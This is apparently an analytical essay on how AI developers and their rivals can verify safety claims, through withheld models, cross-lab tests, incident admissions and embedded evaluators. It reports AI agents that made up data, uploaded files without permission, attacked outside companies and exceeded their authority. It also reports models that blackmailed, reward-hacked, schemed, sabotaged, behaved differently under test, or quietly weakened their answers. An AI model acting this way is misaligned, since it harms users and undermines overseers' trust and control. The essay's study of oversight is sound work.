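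Other restrictions hurt competitors more than the company that imposes them. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours. Anthropic then made the limits visible but kept them. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay in the newsletter of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses Anthropic of using safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors".

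Anthropic may have had a sincere reason for the restriction, since anyone who fears an uncontrolled race would rather not speed up other people's research. But it lost only the goodwill and business of some researchers, and the restriction slowed its competitors. A careless company would find that trade at least as attractive as a careful one would. Competitors should therefore not treat the restriction as evidence about Anthropic's caution, and they have some reason to resent it.

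### What competitors did next

No competitor in these cases publicly held back a model because another developer had done so first. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding back Claude. OpenAI may not have known what it was competing with, though rumours of an unreleased model could also have made it hurry. Anthropic then launched Claude in response to ChatGPT.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral dismissed Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, claiming that his models could find the same flaws. OpenAI also restricted access when it released Astra five months after Mythos Preview. It had its own test results, framework and incident to worry about, so it would have had reason to restrict Astra even if it thought Mythos was a publicity stunt. Anthropic's programme may still have made the idea easier to sell to customers.

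Anthropic's competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the founding partners of Project Glasswing, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, and could see for themselves how good Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. This would have helped them decide whether the danger was real, but it didn't show them how Anthropic guarded the model or used it internally.

Rosenstock suggests that careful companies could use their technological lead to make certain signals the norm among competitors. If restricting access to cyber features becomes normal, the public will be safer, but the practice will not distinguish careful companies from careless ones, just as Responsible Care did not in the chemical industry. A developer that wants others to believe it is careful will then have to give up something more.

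A developer that holds back a model gives its competitors an opportunity, whether or not they believe its reasons. Customers still want the capability, and the first company to offer an equivalent will get them. Suppose that four rivals each have an independent 10% chance per month of releasing one. The developer's head start would last two months about 43% of the time and six months only 8% of the time. Once a rival released an equivalent, defenders would also lose the time they had to patch their software before attackers caught up. Anthropic acknowledged this when it described Glasswing as a way to prepare before similar models became common.

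### A model can be withheld and still in use

A developer that doesn't sell a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. For competitors, this may be the most serious objection to treating a withheld model as evidence of caution, because they can lose a race to a model that nobody outside the developer has seen.

Withholding a model lets its developer use for research the computing power that would have served customers, and it keeps competitors from using the model to speed up their own work. These gains offset some of the lost sales. Internal use alone doesn't, because the developer could use the model internally even if it released it. Suppose a developer loses 1.5 in sales by waiting, but gains 0.4 from the extra computing power and 0.3 from its competitors' slower progress. Its net loss is 0.8, which a careless developer would also accept. Both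 gains grow as the model gets better at AI research, until withholding it is in the developer's own interest.

Withholding a model can also make cooperation harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on how soon each developer's progress shows up in a release. At a yearly disaster risk of 11%, restraint could hold only if that lag was three months or less. If a developer that normally releases its models two months after building them withholds one for two more months, the lag grows to four. Its rival can then no longer be sure that a lack of releases means slow progress.

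Publishing a system card for the withheld model fixes much of this, because the rival learns immediately how far the developer has got. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview. Competitors heard about GPT-6.1 Astra through the press, which may not find out about every shelved model.

An unreleased model can also do damage, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. Keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from escaping its tests or a thief from stealing it. Withholding Mythos Preview was therefore better evidence that its developer was careful about misuse by customers than that it was careful about its own systems.

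To show that it wasn't racing, a developer would have to stop using the model for its own research or stop training the next one. This would hurt a careless company far more than a delayed launch, because it would lose the lead it cares about as well as sales. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 came closer to this than anything it did with Astra's release. But customers and competitors had only OpenAI's word that the training had stopped, whereas they can see at once when a product is missing from the market.

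## Which safety claims can a rival check for itself?

A rival that can test a claim doesn't need to trust the company that made it. Economists call a disclosure verifiable when the listener, or someone the listener trusts, can check whether it is true. The speaker can still leave things out, but the listener can detect a lie. Competitors can check a released model's answers this way, but they could not check whether OpenAI had really paused its training.

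### Why silence ought to look bad

In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) analyzed what happens when sellers can prove how good their products are. Buyers assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide, so even a seller of mediocre goods does better by proving that they are mediocre than by keeping quiet.

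The developer from the discussion of cheap talk runs a share *t* of the recommended safety tests, where *t* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose it can now prove *t* to a rival for free, and the rival knows this.

1. If every developer stays silent, the rival's estimate for each is 0.5. Those with *t* above 0.5 gain by publishing their proof.
2. The silent ones now all have *t* below 0.5, so the rival's estimate for them drops to 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 then publish too.
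3. The estimate drops to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer that ran no tests has nothing to gain by publishing.

Economists call this unravelling. The developer has to reveal everything because it wants to look good, the same motive that gave rivals no reason to believe the claims they couldn't check.

A rival can't treat every gap in a system card as an admission of poor safety practice. That inference requires conditions that AI developers don't meet, and a gap can have other causes, as with the companies that scored zero for protecting unreleased weights.

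One is that the rival must know what evidence exists. Suppose it thinks there is only a probability *e* that the developer ever measured *t*. A silent developer may then have bad results or no results, and the rival can't tell which. Developers with bad results can hide among those with none, and they do so whenever *t* is below

√(1 − *e*) / (1 + √(1 − *e*))

| Probability that the developer has measured *t* | Developers that hide their result |
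|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | Those with *t* below 0.09 |
| 90% | Those with *t* below 0.24 |
| 75% | Those with *t* below 0.33 |
| 50% | Those with *t* below 0.41 |

Even a 1% doubt protects the worst developers. A developer that expected to do badly on a test could also skip it, and would get the same benefit of the doubt as long as its rivals assumed the result was missing for innocent reasons.

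Checking also costs time and skill. A claim that competitors could check in principle, but never do, is cheap talk in practice.

Finally, developers have innocent reasons for secrecy. Brundage notes that the evidence needed to show that a company is behaving well may compromise its security, its users' privacy or its intellectual property. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as valuable secrets. The problem is worst between rivals, because a competitor could make the most use of the secrets. If publishing the proof gave away secrets worth 0.2 on the scale of *t*, developers with *t* below 0.4 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had the proof. Careless developers can also give these reasons for withholding evidence.

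### From model behaviour to locked rooms

Some claims come much closer than others to the verifiable disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. The table lists claims from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What a rival would need | What it still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A released model misbehaves at a certain rate | Access to the model | Whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
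| A published test gives a certain score | The test materials and access to the model | Whether the developer left out worse results from other tests |
| A particular incident happened | The victim's account or the logs | How many other incidents there were |
| An unreleased model gave a certain result | The model itself | Almost anything, until release |
| The company guards its weights and monitors its own use of models | Access to its systems and staff | Almost anything |

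Outsiders often test released models, and any competitor could do the same without asking permission. Gray Swan, a start-up that tracks risks in AI models, measured how often models reward hack, meaning they get a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

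Even these results need careful reading. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done better partly because it is more likely to recognise when it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make test results informative outside the settings in which testers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks test results are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

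Competitors can't test the claims at the bottom of the table, whether they are accusations or reassurances. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe developers have often not deployed their internal safeguards. Their contacts make them worth listening to, but a competitor can't find out which safeguards were missing, or where.

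### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that its rival could test the models themselves, which gave the rival more access than ordinary customers get.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An "auditing agent", a version of Claude, did most of the work by playing users and inventing situations in which a model might misbehave. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations with the models'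 names hidden. OpenAI (2025) ran its existing tests on the two Claude models and compared the results with those of its own models.

| Tester | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with clearly harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more than the Claude models. o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Flattering users | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
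| Anthropic | Blackmail in staged scenarios | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, in a version not comparable with the other models' |
| OpenAI | Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting users who try to break the safeguards | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Answering hard factual questions | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more things up |
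| OpenAI | Scheming against instructions | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did it least |

Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that favoured the other's models, and such praise is more believable from a rival than from the developer itself. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", and OpenAI ranked the Claude models first at following instructions. OpenAI also reported that Anthropic had confirmed some of its internal findings, such as the strength of its reasoning models, though only OpenAI knows how closely the findings matched.

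The tests also showed how two honest companies could arrive at different numbers for the same model. Anthropic's tools suited Claude, which is partly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the tooling. One of OpenAI's tests was easier for Claude because people had written its prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. In another, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, so a competitor that measured a somewhat higher rate of misbehaviour than a system card reported would have poor grounds for calling the card false.

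In the long conversations, several models at first pushed back when a simulated user described delusional beliefs, but began to encourage those beliefs after a few turns. This supports Anthropic's later warning, which Business Standard reported, that single questions can miss how a model behaves.

But customers already had all of these models when the tests began, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The tests covered the models but not the filters around the finished products, and neither company looked at how the other trained and secured its models or used them internally.

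### Why there has been no second round

Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped the tests would become a regular practice, and both companies planned to expand them, according to iAfrica. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the logistics and the need for expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials could reach more people. Anthropic has released several of its tests, so a competitor can run them on its own models and on Anthropic's.

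OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September. Lawyers for both companies had discussed a binding contract earlier in the year. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the talks as still under way, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits the second account better.

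The same month, Elon Musk proposed a broader arrangement in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would test one another's models before release, but he admitted that his competitors had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Testing before release would have covered models that the contract between OpenAI and Anthropic left out.

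Ehsan suggests that companies might refuse cross-testing because a competitor would learn where a model breaks and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that released a model after a rival's written warning would also have created evidence for anyone who later sued it. Musk said the liability "would be enormous". Companies' lawyers therefore have reason to oppose cross-testing, even though it is attractive to regulators. Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors who share sensitive information or agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter them, and notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows.

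Rivals can also lose their access. Anthropic restricted OpenAI's use of Claude for breaching its terms of service shortly before the 2025 results came out, according to SQ Magazine. In August 2026, OpenAI moved to cut off access to its models for a coding tool that Musk's SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It reversed the decision in December under a new agreement with stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Public access is hard to withdraw completely, but a test on the scale of the 2025 exchange requires the other company's cooperation.

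Enemies have done more than this to verify each other's claims. Brundage cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

### When a better score isn't more care

A competitor that reproduces a score still has to decide what the score measures. *Safety-washing* means presenting work or policies as evidence of safety when they show little about it. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how this can happen with benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, by comparing dozens of models' safety scores with their general ability. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get higher safety scores, and announce progress on safety.

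Suppose a new model scores 76 on a safety benchmark where its predecessor scored 60, but its general ability alone would predict a score of 75. Only one point of the 16-point gain could reflect extra care about safety. Competitors can correct for general ability themselves, because they can run the same benchmark on many companies' models.

The study dates from 2024, and later tests have given more mixed results. Bowman and colleagues corrected for ability by comparing each model's success at secret sabotage with its success at its assigned task. Without that correction, an abler model would have looked more dangerous than it was, whereas the usual error is to make abler models look safer than they are. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, so extra ability didn't always improve safety results.

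Gray Swan's results fit less well with the 2024 finding. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked their tests more often than open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, although open-weight models as a group are less capable than the best closed ones. Differences that large probably come partly from how each company trains its models. Closed models generally did better than open ones at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, which Gray Swan also measured, but this could reflect either the models' ability or their developers' care.

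### Admissions, and who spoke first

Unflattering admissions, which lawyers call statements against interest, are easier to believe than reassurances. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used an exposed access key to fetch data during training and invented the data when that failed. It also disclosed that another had uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. Competitors would have had trouble discovering either incident themselves, but they can safely believe both disclosures.

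What an admission shows about the company's care is less obvious. Suppose a careful developer has a serious incident in 20% of years and admits 90% of its incidents, while a careless one has an incident in 60% of years and admits 20%. Outsiders expose half of those that a company keeps quiet. The rival begins by thinking that the two types are equally likely. (All the rates are invented.)

| What the rival hears in a year | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Rival's estimate that the developer is careful |
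|---|---|---|---|
| The developer admits an incident | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Someone else exposes one | 1% | 24% | 4% |
| Nothing | 81% | 64% | 56% |

A developer that admits an incident looks slightly more careful than one that stays silent, and a developer whose incident is exposed by someone else looks far less careful than either. But if a victim has already gone public and the developer expects to be named, a careless developer would confess as readily as a careful one. If both admit 90% of such incidents, the estimated chance that a developer is careful after an admission is only 25%. A rival should therefore check whether the developer or the victim disclosed the incident first.

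| Event in 2026 | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents invented data and uploaded files | OpenAI disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic's test agents attacked outside companies | Anthropic disclosed it, later the same month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
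| Google ran extra evaluations of Deep Think | Google mentioned them when the Midas Project asked a second time |

Anthropic's disclosure falls somewhere in the middle. Apparently nobody had accused the company, but people were looking for similar cases after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions that followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Admitting an incident is less risky for a company when others are doing the same.

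Admissions can also be selective. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim, and many of the 80 may be small. If he is even roughly right, though, competitors had heard from OpenAI about only some of its incidents.

### What former employees can add

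Former employees can describe things that outside tests can't detect. Kahn's account of the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power came from people who knew the team's work, and a rival could not have discovered the shortage by questioning GPT-4.

Many public resignations are less useful to a competitor. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, so he was well placed to compare the two, but the charge he made when he resigned was a judgement about the whole industry. La Tercera reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This is good evidence that Anthropic's staff take the danger seriously, but a rival can learn almost nothing from it about whether the company finishes its tests on time.

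Silence from former staff can also be informative, especially when many people would have known about a problem. Suppose each person who knows about a neglected safeguard has an independent 5% chance of speaking out within a year. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If three know, it is 14%. Competitors would probably hear about an under-resourced research team sooner or later, but not about a decision made by a few security engineers.

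People who speak out about a developer's safety practices are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy. They may have seen only one team, their knowledge goes out of date, and some now work for a competitor or still own shares in the developer. A competitor can learn more by hiring such a person and asking questions, but confidentiality agreements limit what that person can say.

Brundage proposes a worldwide scheme that would pay people for evidence of misconduct by AI developers, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud. Anyone could earn a reward by showing, for instance, that a developer had deceptively chosen which model to give its outside testers. Brundage hopes that large enough rewards would deter most companies from making false claims, so the scheme would seldom have to pay. It would need careful design, because it could also tempt people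 to leak dangerous technology or to cause the misconduct they then report.

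## Can outside evaluators vouch for what rivals cannot see?

A developer won't let a competitor read its security plans, but it may let in an assessor that both companies trust. The assessor studies the evidence and publishes a conclusion, so the competitor learns the result without seeing the secrets. This should lead more companies to disclose. In the earlier disclosure example, proving how much testing a company had done revealed secrets worth 0.2, and developers that ran less than 40% of the recommended tests stayed silent. If publishing an assessor's conclusion revealed only 0.05, only developers below 10% would stay silent.

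The competitor then has to trust the assessor. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* both report that Anthropic thinks an assessor needs four things. It needs enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to share its developers' aims. It must be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. It needs access to training and safeguards as well as finished models, and it must be free to publish what it finds.

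Even a good assessor can't confirm a claim that is too vague to be false. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which does much of this assessment, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about keeping control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify. She would rather outsiders investigate open questions about risk and publish the evidence than check a company's statements one by one. Rivals might also learn more from that, since they want to know what a company does, and the company's own description may leave out the important parts.

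### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such assessments. Auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, much as financial auditors check a company's accounts. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models.

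Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company. The right-hand columns below apply the levels to a rival's questions.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What a favourable audit could tell a rival | What it would leave open |
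|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline | A particular system did well in the auditors' tests | Whether the company gave the auditors complete information, and how it runs everything else |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The company manages its risks reasonably well as a whole, according to evidence that includes confidential records | Whether the company hid something |
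| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The same, with fewer of the company's statements taken on trust | Whether a determined company deceived the auditors |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything important | What the company will do next |

A rival that worries about deliberate deception therefore can't get the assurance it wants. It would have to settle for AAL-2, which should expose ordinary carelessness but might not expose a company trying to fool its auditors.

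The paper had more than 40 contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work. They know its difficulties but stand to benefit if developers adopt the plan.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Amodei had promised this a month earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models.

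The six have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share relevant details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The six also may not share what they learn with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

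Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

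METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, as CNA explains in a Reuters report.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Highest | Employee-like | Much the same as the middle tier |

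SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from that tier should carry less weight with a rival, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR had assessed Anthropic several times before October. None of the reports below came from the six embedded staff.

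| Published in 2026 | Subject | Terms | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Redactions in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR saw the full report | It judged publicly whether the redactions were justified |
| May | The section on automated AI research in the February risk report | – | Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October | The section on misaligned models in the August risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions |
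| 5 November | The section on automated AI research in the August risk report | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | Risk was low, but a warning threshold may already have been crossed |
| 5 November | How much faster Anthropic's research has become | As above | About twice as fast as before |

The reviews differ a good deal in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could tell whether Anthropic's argument held together, but not whether Anthropic had left something out.

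METR investigated the company in much more depth for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

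The companion review shows what an outsider with access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

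Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have reassured competitors more than the private report justified, and they couldn't have discovered this themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra went further, saying in her own name that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

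This is one case, and it concerns the speed of research. It gives a rival little information about how well Anthropic guards its models.

### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have offered

Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, lists four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
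|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed. A broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks, with a second assessment planned for early 2027) | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
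| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's terms are the best documented. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

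Apollo Research can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo Research can't report this if OpenAI won't confirm it and the logs don't show it. Apollo Research can state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. A rival could draw inferences from repeated refusals.

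These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But the engagements are short, and the assessors have no access to staff conversations on Slack. thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most serious gap for a competitor, because it lacks that information.

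Other critics object to OpenAI's control over the process. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Three former safety researchers, whom OpenAI fired after they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was still haggling with outside auditors over small improvements in access when everyone knew Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three may hold a grudge, but the published terms support them on this point.

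OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Plans for a second Transluce assessment with broader access give the reply some support.

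Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September, so they have also agreed to independent evaluation. A competitor can't tell from their signatures who the evaluators will be, what they will see or what they can publish. Google DeepMind and Meta have some experience of giving outsiders access. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, both worked with METR, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, on a study of what AI models could get away with inside the companies that built them. xAI was not among the four companies.

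### Who chooses the evaluators, and who controls what they publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI each pick their own evaluators, and a company can pick a lenient one. But Anthropic chose to keep working with METR after METR (2026) faulted the February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. A company looking for a lenient evaluator would more likely have replaced METR.

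Some rivals also have their own experience with METR. OpenAI knows from the Hugging Face investigation how thoroughly METR investigates and how fairly it reports, so it has better grounds than the public for judging how far to trust METR's findings about Anthropic. xAI may have no such experience.

Goodfire is a weaker candidate for an independent check. thezvi describes its role as close to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. But its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so it isn't well placed to reassure anyone else.

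Brundage and colleagues want to make it harder for companies to shop around for auditors. They propose standard terms for every audit, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

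Control over publication matters as much as the choice of evaluator. About two days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A company's position in private negotiations is better evidence of what it wants than its announcements are, so competitors have some reason to think neither company was keen on independent scrutiny.

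A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open, and the terms it announced gave up the veto it had held over Jurkovic and colleagues' review. Competitors can judge the final terms without knowing why Anthropic accepted them. They should eventually see unfavorable reviews too, rather than only the ones Anthropic was willing to release.

### What can six people see?

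"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. Banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

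The experience of METR's investigators at OpenAI supports him. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A competitor mainly wants to know whether a company is careless in general, and six evaluators have a fair chance of catching one that is, though they will miss most isolated lapses. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50 safety practices and the evaluators have time to examine ten, chosen at random. If the company neglects one practice, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If it neglects five, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one.

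The calculation assumes that the company doesn't know which practices the evaluators will examine. If they agree on the scope beforehand, a careless company can maintain the ten practices to be examined and neglect the other 40, and the evaluators will find nothing. This gives a rival a strong reason to prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which six people can follow up whatever they come across, to OpenAI's four defined projects. Conversations with staff help for the same reason. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

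### Depending on the company for access

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers give it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and research. In the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data, so it presumably relied on Anthropic's own models for some of the analysis.

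Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is more serious. A bank examiner has a legal right to be in the building, whereas METR is there because Anthropic allows it. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report could lose its access and be unable to do its work, so it might soften some of its wording without being asked.

METR has criticised Anthropic publicly and kept its access, which gives some reassurance. Anthropic also has a reason not to throw METR out, because competitors would notice and probably assume the worst about whatever METR had been about to publish. This deterrent is weaker for a company whose evaluators come for a fixed period, because it can decline to renew. OpenAI's assessments last weeks or months, so a rival would have trouble telling a punishment from the planned end of a project. Amodei proposed in November that legislation should require embedded evaluators,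 which would remove much of the problem.
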